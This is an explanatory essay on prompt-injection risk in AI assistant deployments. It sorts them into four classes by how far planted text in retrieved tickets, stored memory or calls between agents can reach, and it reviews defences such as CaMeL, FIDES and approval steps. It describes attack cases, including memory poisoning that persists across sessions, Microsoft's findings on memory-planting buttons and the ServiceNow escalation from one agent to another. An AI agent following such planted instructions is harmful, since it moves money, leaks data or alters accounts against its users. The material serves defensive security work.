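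A change belongs in class 2 only if somebody is likely to notice and reverse it before it does serious harm. Staff could restore an account's old email address in seconds, but that doesn't help if a thief has already reset the password. Refunds are in class 3 because the shop would have to persuade a customer to return the money.

Class 4 comes last because its steps can create new paths. Suppose a planted ticket leads an agent to give a stranger a staff login. The stranger can then edit the help pages, which the shop had left off its list of untrusted sources, and can reach every step that relies on them. The shop's trace doesn't show these paths because they did not exist when the developer drew it. A class 3 step can cause large losses, but the trace still shows what it can do.

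A real product has had a flaw of this kind. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration by the network company Cisco in which a malicious package rewrote the memory files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The planted text then affected every project and session, even after a reboot, until Anthropic blocked that route.

The classes are ordered by how far a company can trust its trace to limit the harm, not by cost. An assistant that can export a customer database worth $5 million is in class 3, while one that can save a wrong delivery preference for an agent to use later is in class 4. The company still needs the expected loss and the worst case to decide what to spend.

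Memory puts a deployment in class 4 only if a later step in class 2 or above relies on it. If the memory only affects later answers to a reader, the reader still decides whether to act on them, and the deployment stays in class 1 unless breadth or stakes raise it to a higher class.

Breadth raises a deployment from class 1 to class 2 if one planted text would mislead dozens of people before anyone was likely to notice. It raises a deployment to class 3 if the company could no longer find and correct the people affected, because then nobody can undo the harm. The threshold of dozens is a judgement, and another company could reasonably choose a different one.

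Stakes raise a deployment to at least class 3 if one wrong output could injure somebody or make them lose their job, home or liberty. A CV scorer that rejects most applicants before a recruiter sees them is therefore in class 3, even though it has no tools. Neither breadth nor stakes can raise a deployment to class 4, because a wrong answer does not create new paths just by being dangerous or widely read.

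### The shop's five versions

| Version | Worst step that the planted text can reach | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Staff read a wrong draft | 1 | Staff decide what to send and can check the returns policy |
| Answering | Customers read a wrong policy under the shop's name | 2 | It would be class 1, but one ticket misleads 60 customers a month |
| Deciding | The payment software issues a refund | 3 | The money leaves the shop |
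| Coding | A function or package joins the shop's software | 4 | Every later return runs the code, and other developers may copy it |
| Acting | The agent changes the email address on an account | 4 | Password resets go to the new address |

The answering version is the hardest to place. It is in class 2 on the assumption that the shop can correct a wrong answer before most customers rely on it. If the shop had to honour every wrong answer, each one would in effect spend the shop's money, and class 3 would fit better.

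The order matches the expected losses calculated earlier for four of the versions, but this only shows that the two are consistent, because those invented figures come from the same example.

### Shared indexes

The table describes the shop running one version at a time. If the shop runs two versions on the same index, the drafting version may no longer belong in class 1.

The closed tickets in the shop's index include the replies that staff sent. If staff miss the error in a draft about twelve-month returns and send it, the draft enters the index as a staff reply. When the deciding version looks up the returns policy, it may now retrieve both the customer's original claim and a staff member's confirmation of it. The drafting version has no tools, but it has altered memory that refunds rely on, which puts it in class 4. If the shop kept these replies out of the index, the drafting version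 would return to class 1.

A list of either assistant's tools would miss this path, because the assistants are connected only through the index. A company needs a separate list for each index of who and what can write to it and which systems read it.

Customers can also affect each other through a shared store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, a 2025 paper, showed that an attacker could plant records in an agent's memory just by sending it ordinary queries. The agent retrieved those records when it answered a victim's query.

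### Planted text in stored memory

Many agents save notes at the end of a session and load some of them in later sessions. *MemHarmBench* (2026) gives an example in which planted text names a company called Harbor Clearing as the recipient. When the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent still names Harbor Clearing. Because the agent completes the task, the user has little reason to look for a problem.

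Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how often this happens. They added one planted instruction to one tool result in an agent's first task, then gave the agent more tasks in office work, travel, banking or Slack messaging. The attacker did nothing further. They repeated this with five memory systems, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A plain instruction affected at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. They then had another model refine the wording for each system, which gave the results in the middle columns here:

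| Memory system | Followed in the first task | Followed in at least one later task | Followed later when memory already held about 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 26% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 25% | 67% | 45% |

A test that stopped after the first task would have given Graphiti a rate of 4%, even though the instruction took effect later in 30% of runs. The later figures are higher partly because the instruction had several chances to work, but an instruction in a real agent's memory would also have several chances.

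The last column comes from a test that was harder for the attacker, in which the tasks also switched between subjects. The drop is large, and for Letta it is a drop to zero. The older experiments in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) show a similar pattern. When GPT-4o-mini started with correct and relevant memories, attackers planted a record only 25% of the time. A new agent with an empty memory therefore seems most at risk, although the instruction still got through in four of the five systems in *MemoryDojo* when their memories were crowded.

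Planted text can also multiply, because an agent that retrieves a planted note and acts on it may save a record of that action as another note. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems, so deleting the original entry may not remove the instruction.

An agent's design greatly affects how often planted text enters its memory and influences later sessions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, ran the same open model in two agent systems. OpenClaw saved the planted text in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. The saved text then influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Overall, attacks succeeded in roughly 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to search for it.

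The gap was widest for false content worded as an ordinary fact, which OpenClaw saved in 8% of cases and Hermes in 65%. Hermes can also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, the kind of memory closest to code, and refine it each time it runs. If the task included a planted step, the agent may treat that step as tested and build on it.

The risk also depends on the model. In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), 91.5% of attempts to use a planted document to make GPT-5.5 save false memories about how an agent should act for its user succeeded, compared with 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across six models, the whole attack, from document to harmful action, succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request was on a related subject, and in at most 5% when it was unrelated. The subject matters because the system has to retrieve a planted memory, just as it has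 to retrieve a planted passage.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and it planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases on each. They had picked attacks that had already worked, so the result shows that the flaw exists in real products but not how common it is.

Xie and colleagues found that an attacker can plant false facts more easily than cause harmful actions. In 486 test cases, 73.6% of attempts to plant a fact affected a later session, compared with 35.5% of attempts to change what the agent did. Their attacker typed the text directly to the agent, so the rates for text hidden in a document may differ.

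The best evidence on the other side comes from coding agents. Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to get Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to overwrite their memory files by showing them outside text, though they tried this only in an early exploration and give no success rate. The result fits the comparison of OpenClaw and Hermes, since an agent that rarely rewrites its memory is harder to poison. But once planted text was in the files, it could influence both current and later sessions.

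Companies are already trying to plant memories in users' AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies, in 60 days of email traffic. The companies had put the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and free tools for making such buttons are available online.

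These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many assistants saved the memory. It notes that some of the methods no longer work. The text arrived through a link the user clicked, so this was not poisoned retrieval, but the effect on later retrieval could be the same. Microsoft points out that an assistant told to trust a website may also trust what strangers write in the site's comments. Because of one saved sentence, the assistant would then give more weight to text from people who had nothing to do with the button.

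A chat assistant with such a memory is still in class 1 if it only gives advice on topics such as event planning. Several of the prompts came from health and financial sites, where the stakes could put the same assistant in class 3.

### Agents that call other agents

A weak agent can also reach a privileged step by asking a stronger agent to carry it out. AppOmni, which sells security software for business platforms, demonstrated this in 2025 on ServiceNow, which many companies use to handle internal support tickets.

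Its researcher, Aaron Costello, set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents. One read tickets and sorted them into categories, and the other could read and change records. He created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket containing instructions to copy the text of a restricted ticket into the new one, and to find another agent if the first agent couldn't do it.

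When an administrator asked the sorting agent to process the ticket, the software found the stronger agent and passed it the job. That agent ran with the administrator's privileges, so it could open the restricted ticket. It copied the contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out and to give a user the administrator role.

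The sorting agent belonged in class 4 because it could reach an agent that grants permissions, even though its own tools only let it read a ticket and suggest a category. An agent should have at least the class of any agent it can call, unless a gate separates them.

AppOmni has a product to sell and gives no success rates. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue kept at MIT, records the finding as research on a risk rather than as an incident. The attack relied on ServiceNow's default settings, which put agents in the same team when a company deployed them to the same chat channel, and let them find each other. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow confirmed that the default behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation.

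Agents may also trust each other too much. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences, and planted text corrupted between 55% and 67% of cases. Text from a tool or another agent did more damage than text from the user.

People can also connect systems by copying and pasting. A nurse might paste an assistant's summary into a patient's record, from which other software calculates a dose. The assistant has no access to the record, and its developer may not know that anyone does this. The only way to find such a path is to ask users where they put the output. If they routinely paste it without checking it, the path continues into the next system.

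### Hard cases

An assistant that can read a company's files and answer questions, but can't change anything, is still in class 3 if its chat window loads images from any web address. The answer itself can then send private data out, as happened with EchoLeak. If the window shows links without loading them, the user has to click before anything leaves. That is a weak safeguard because the link can look like a normal source, so class 3 is still the safer choice. An assistant that sees only public pages has no private data to disclose and can stay in class 1.

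A medical reference tool for nurses also only informs a person who decides, but a wrong dose can kill, so the stakes put it in class 3. The tool could stay in class 1 when the user is a hospital pharmacist who checks every dose against an independent reference, because that check is a gate. But a nurse on a night shift may have opened the tool because there was no time to look the dose up elsewhere, so if both use the same tool, the nurse's use determines its class.

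Some coding assistants only draft changes, which a developer then accepts or rejects. Such a deployment is in class 4 rather than class 1 if the build server tests a change before anyone reviews it, because planted code can steal the server's keys during the test. If the tests run on an isolated machine without keys, the class depends on how reliably reviewers catch planted code.

An agent may ask its user to approve each payment, and the user may always click yes. A log of 500 approvals and no refusals doesn't show whether the user would stop a wrong payment, because all 500 may have been correct. The company could test this by mixing in some wrong requests. If the user approves all 20 wrong payments in such a test, they probably catch fewer than 14% of wrong payments, and the agent belongs in the same class as one that pays without asking. The Frontier Model Forum adds that reviewing each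 output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel.

The approval step may not be active. ServiceNow lets a company mark individual tools as supervised, so that a person has to confirm each use. AppOmni found another setting, off by default, that when turned on overrides this for any agent with at least one unsupervised tool. If the override applies, a company that checked only its payment tool's settings would record an approval step that was not active.

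### Do most systems end up in class 3 or 4?

A scheme that rates almost everything as dangerous doesn't help anyone choose between deployments. Three of the shop's five versions are in class 3 or 4, and most useful agents can spend money, send data or save memories. OWASP's score has a similar problem, as its worked examples showed.

The objection is partly right. Class 4 contains both an agent that can change one customer's login and a coding agent that can publish software to millions of people, so a company can't decide which to fix first from the class alone. It also has to compare expected losses and worst cases within the class.

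Many systems are in a high class partly because they have permissions that their task doesn't need, which a company can remove. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries may be in class 4 only because it connects to the customer database through an account that can also edit logins. The trace shows that step and the path to it, which is more useful than the class number. A high class is a problem only when the dangerous step is the system's purpose, as with an agent that pays invoices.

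Many deployments are in the lower classes. An assistant that drafts replies, one that sorts photographs into folders and one that summarises public news for a single reader can each be in class 1 or 2. The classes count only paths that start with text an outsider can write. A payroll agent that reads only figures from the finance department is therefore not at risk from poisoned retrieval, though it may be risky for other reasons.

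### What happens when someone adds a tool?

A class describes a deployment on the day of the trace, and it goes out of date when someone connects a new tool, which can take minutes. OWASP counts the lack of an authoritative list of an agent's tools as a key risk, and a company without such a list can't tell when to trace again. On ServiceNow, an agent's class could change without anyone touching that agent, if a colleague published a stronger one to the same channel.

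Any assessment of a changing system needs updating, but updating a trace takes less work than starting again. If a system has four untrusted sources and six privileged steps, there are 24 pairs to check. Adding a step creates four more pairs, one for each source, and adding a source creates one for each existing step. However, a new memory, a shared index or a connection between agents can join paths that used to be separate, so the operator should trace the whole system again after adding one.

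Replacing the model doesn't change the deployment's class, because the trace already assumes that the model follows planted text. But success rates measured on the old model go out of date, and so does any evidence about gates that relied on those rates.

Adding a tool can also make text already in the index more dangerous. Suppose the shop starts with the answering version, and somebody plants a ticket saying that refunds for damaged goods go to a particular bank account. For a year, the worst the ticket can do is confuse a customer. Then the shop connects the assistant to its payment software, and the same ticket could send money to that account. Checking only new tickets would miss it, so the shop has to search what it has already stored before it connects the tool.

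## Which safeguards lower a deployment's class

A company whose assistant is in class 4 can lower its class only by limiting what happens when the model follows planted text, because the trace already assumes that it does. The company can remove a tool, restrict the assistant's emails to a fixed list of people or add a check that the model can't satisfy. Each of these removes a path or limits a step. Filters, model training and tags that mark untrusted text make the model less likely to follow planted text, so bad outcomes become rarer, but they don't change the class.

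### Should a low failure rate count?

Suppose a new filter cuts the rate at which the shop's acting assistant follows planted text from 30% to 0.3%. The expected loss from wrongful account changes drops from $90,000 a month to $900, so leaving the assistant in class 4 may seem unreasonable. Fixed software fails too; Meta blamed the Instagram takeovers on a bug in ordinary code. The procedure even accepts a person as a gate if that person is known to reject wrong requests, and a person's reliability is also a matter of rates.

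A filter with a low average attack success rate may still fail nearly every time against a particular wording, and researchers have beaten many published filters by adapting their attacks. Rewording a support ticket, by contrast, has no effect on a rule that customers must confirm a new email address from the old one. The code that enforces the rule may have a bug, but a developer can fix it.

Human approval is harder to justify as a reason to lower a deployment's class, because wording can fool people as well as models. It should count mainly when the reviewer has information that the attacker didn't supply, such as the bank details on file. A second model that checked payments against the same file might also count to some extent, so the distinction between human and model checks is not absolute.

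Failure rates still matter when a company decides whether a stricter design is worthwhile. In *SPA* (2026), attacks on an agent succeeded in only four of 949 runs, all during the same banking task. The researchers then added information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what it may influence. No attack succeeded after that, but the agent completed only 29.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.0%. Such a drop may be worthwhile for an assistant that moves money, but not for one that books meeting rooms.

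A company can reasonably run a class 4 system with a good filter. It should still record the system as class 4, so that whoever changes the model or adds a tool knows what a successful attack could do.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

Under the rule that David C relays, a model has only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing. In his example, nobody would give a random outsider access to a company's privileged tools, so a model reading email from outsiders shouldn't have access either.

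Biba's integrity model of 1977 contains a similar rule for ordinary programs. Every program and file has an integrity level, which is higher the more the system trusts it. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program s that reads an object o gets a new level:

i(s) = min(i(s), i(o))

A program at level 3 that reads a file at level 1 drops to level 1. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe an audit version of the policy, in which any higher-level file that the program then modifies also drops to the program's level. In the shop's shared index, a staff reply drafted from a customer's ticket would enter at the customer's level, so the assistant that decides refunds could not treat it as the shop's own policy.

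Unlike Biba's levels, which form a single scale, David C's rule depends on who the author is. A customer may cancel her own order but not someone else's, so her ticket should give the assistant no power over another customer's account. If the assistant reads tickets from several customers, it should keep only the privileges that all of them have, which may be none.

Both rules make an assistant much less useful because reading can only remove privileges. An assistant that starts the day by summarising the inbox would lose most of its tools for the tasks that follow. A new session restores them, but only if no notes are carried over from the old one.

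Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured how a rule much like this one affects task completion. They blocked most consequential tool calls by a basic GPT-4o agent once it had read untrusted data. With no attacker present, the share of banking tasks it completed dropped from 98.8% to 37.5%. Many of these tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, but after reading the file it could no longer schedule a payment.

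### CaMeL on an email request

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, illustrate the approach with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe:

1. The planning model receives the user's request but no calendar entries. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, has another model format the entries, and emails the result to John Doe's address.
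2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the calendar entries and records where they came from.
3. A second model, which has no tools, formats the entries. The interpreter records that the new text comes from the calendar.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the call against fixed policies, such as whether John Doe may see this data. If the call breaks a policy, the interpreter blocks it.

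Suppose a stranger sends the user a calendar invitation containing an instruction to forward her inbox to an outside address. The formatting model may try to follow the instruction, but it can only return text. The planning model never reads the invitation, and its program has no line that opens the inbox. The Frontier Model Forum describes this guarantee as deterministic, because it comes from the interpreter and doesn't depend on a model detecting the attack.

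This protection reduces the number of tasks the assistant can do. If a user asks it to do whatever her boss's latest email requests, the planning model would have to read the email to write the program, and the design doesn't allow that. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, confirm that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. They put the reduction from designs of this type at up to 30% on the AgentDojo benchmark.

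*AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports a separate test of CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29.97% of tasks when nobody was attacking. It also used 6.09 million tokens, while Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, used 2.60 million. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model that may write poor programs, so CaMeL would probably complete more tasks with a stronger model.

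### Design patterns for narrower tasks

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, with CaMeL as an example of one of them. All six aim to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a consequential action once the agent has read it:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Almost nothing through retrieved text |
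| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for the planted document |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, and passes on its output without reading it | Change that output |
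| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading any outside data, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Plant text in the material that remains |

Map-reduce suits the recruiter's CV scorer. A separate model reads each CV and fills in fixed fields such as years of experience, and ordinary software does the ranking. A candidate can still trick the model into reporting ten years of experience, but can't make it lower the other candidates' scores. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the candidate could get the same benefit by submitting a particularly good-looking CV.

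Their customer-service example resembles the shop's assistant. They consider planted text a low risk in that example if the chatbot retrieves only internal material and no product reviews, because the company could probably find out which employee was responsible. The shop breaks this condition by indexing customers' tickets every night. If it indexed only help pages that staff had written and checked, the planted ticket could not reach any of the five versions. The shop would lose the solutions in its old tickets unless staff rewrote the useful ones.

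The patterns work by giving up generality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend application-specific agents that combine several patterns.

### FIDES and its cost in completed tasks

FIDES, the design that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible than CaMeL because the agent can decide to read untrusted data and accept the consequences. Every piece of data has a label recording whether it is trusted and who may see it. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can then do one of three things:

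- pass the variable to a tool without reading it;
- have an isolated model, which has no tools, answer a question about it;
- open it, after which the software blocks most consequential calls.

For example, a user asks FIDES to check her three latest emails and add any meeting request to her calendar. The isolated model checks the emails for a request and outputs yes or no, which is all the planning model receives. If the output is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A planted email can create a false meeting, but it can't add a step such as forwarding the inbox.

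In the AgentDojo tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its variables alone and to none when it also checked policies before each call. However, the researchers had labeled as untrusted only the kinds of data that the benchmark's attacks use. The result depends on correct labels, so a company that forgets to label customers' tickets as untrusted won't get the same protection.

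The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed on GPT-4o with no attacker present. The averages are simple means of the four columns:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

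FIDES recovers only a small part of the performance lost to the checks. With the reasoning model o1, its lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. The type of work also matters, because the right action depends on the content of the data in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the secure designs. The secure agent has to finish without help, while a real company would make an undefended agent get approval before every consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could complete with no approvals. Using the model o3-mini, the basic agent completed 24.3% and FIDES 50.1%. Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, completed 59.1% because its planning model is given the policies and can avoid breaking them.

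Other results from 2026 suggest that safeguards will keep making agents less useful for some time. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that better system design can recover only part of the lost usefulness, and that agents also need a safe way to relax the restrictions on particular data. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) warns that an overly strict defence can replace unsafe actions with unfinished tasks and made-up answers. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that 33 of 41 defences also need more computation.

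### False values in a protected plan

In the calendar example, the stranger's invitation can't add a recipient, but it can put a false appointment in the email to John Doe. An email can also make the isolated model in FIDES return an empty summary. The agent still follows the user's intended steps, but with content the attacker chose.

The benchmark figures partly hide this problem. Under AgentDojo's scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with policy checks, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspection. Across their tests, the attacks they discounted included ones that changed a text without changing the agent's actions. This is reasonable in a study of hijacked actions, but a company that sends the altered text to a customer may still suffer a loss.

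*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a defence assuming the attacker fully controls the model. The researchers inserted the malicious tool call themselves, so the result hardly depended on how well the model resists attacks. In 14 cases, the malicious call was the same type of action as the user's own task, so a rule based on action type could not tell them apart. The bookkeeper's invoice has this problem because the plan to look up an account and pay it is correct and only the account number is false.

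A stricter policy can require the account number to come from a trusted source, such as the shop's supplier file. Such a policy is harder to apply to tasks that have to use outside text. In *SPA*, much of the lost usefulness came from plans that the software rejected because they put untrusted data into a protected part of a tool call.

The version of the shop's assistant that decides refunds gains the least from these designs. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may let a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text guide an action, since one bit can hardly contain an instruction. But if the question is whether a customer is entitled to a refund, a false yes could give the customer $200. The shop would do better to store the 30-day limit in its payment software and have the software compare the dates. The planted ticket could not then extend the limit, even if it changed the model's answer.

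### Approval by a person

A person who checks the account number can stop the false payment that a protected plan lets through. But if an agent asks for approval many times a day, its user may stop reading the requests. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and cite studies from 2011 and 2016 in which people became desensitised to security prompts. Those studies predate today's agents, so they are weak evidence of how quickly someone approving an agent's payments would stop paying attention. Meta also notes that a system that follows the Rule of Two can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

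Even an attentive user can miss things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide stolen data in an email as invisible characters. Reviewing a draft is also much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop, and most people can't judge the commands that a coding agent proposes.

Asking the user for approval less often may help. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, the basic agent needed about 48 approvals across all the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19. Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten.

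Asking a user to approve ten actions in one email saves nine interruptions, but it also makes one mistake more harmful. If an attacker has planted one of the actions, a user who skims the email approves it along with the rest. Separate requests would at least have shown the planted action on its own. Kolluri and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that reviewers would stop every attack, so their results don't show which method catches more.

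The content of approval requests probably matters as much as how many there are. "Pay $2,400 to Parcel Supplies?" gives the bookkeeper no reason to refuse. A better request would show that the account number came from an outside email and differs from the one on file. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing people where the data came from, but leave the design of such requests to future work.

### Caps, delays, undo periods and recipient lists

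Some limits work without anyone judging whether a particular request is suspicious. There seems to be little published research on how well they work against planted text, but we can infer what each would do at the shop.

**Spending caps** limit the total loss, as with the $20,000 monthly cap on automatic refunds in the earlier example. The version that decides refunds stays in class 3, however, because money still leaves the shop. A low cap also blocks legitimate refunds in a busy month.

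**Delays** help only if someone uses the time to catch mistakes. Suppose the shop holds every refund for three days. If nobody checks the queue, the wrong refunds still go out, three days late. If separate software compares each purchase date with the 30-day limit and staff cancel the refunds it flags, the shop can reverse the decision before any money leaves, and the step drops to class 2.

**Undo periods** suit changes to records. The shop could email customers at their old address about any change and let them reverse it for 14 days. During that time, it must not send password resets to the new address, because a thief needs only one to take over the account. An undo period can't help with disclosed data, since the recipient has already read it.

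**Fixed recipient lists** can remove a path, as when Email-Bot is limited to trusted recipients. The shop could send order details only to the address on the customer's account, but this fails if the agent can change that address first. Even a list of colleagues leaves some risk, because planted text could lead the agent to ask a coworker to approve something dangerous.

### Safeguards for each class

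The table matches safeguards to the classes. The deployment's new class depends on the worst step that planted text can still reach:

| Class | Safeguards that can lower it | Safeguards that only make harm rarer or smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 4: alters code, permissions or memory | Confirmation outside the chat; tests on a machine without keys, plus reviewers known to catch planted code; no saved memory from untrusted text | Code scanners, filters on what the agent saves |
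| 3: spends money, discloses data or can't be undone | A delay with a check that people act on; fixed recipients; a chat window that loads no outside images | Spending caps, untested approval |
| 2: can be undone, or misleads many people | Removing the tool; keeping outsiders' text out of the index | Filters, model training |
| 1: informs a person who decides | None needed | Marking which text came from outsiders |

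The shop can now recompute the class of its acting version, which was in class 4 because a planted ticket could change the email address on an account:

| Step | Old class | New safeguard | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the email address on an account | 4 | Software sends a code and the proposed new address to the old address, and the customer must enter the code on the shop's own website | Out of reach |
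| Email order details to someone | 3 | Software fills in a fixed template and sends it only to the address on the account | 1 |
| Move a delivery to another day | 2 | None | 2 |

If these are the only privileged steps and the chat window loads no outside images, the deployment drops from class 4 to class 2. The fixed recipient protects nothing until the shop has secured the address.

The model is as easy to fool as before, and the ticket is still in the index. Planted text can still move deliveries and mislead customers about returns. The safeguards also inconvenience honest customers who have lost access to an old email account. They can no longer change the address through the assistant and have to prove their identity to staff, whom thieves can also try to deceive.
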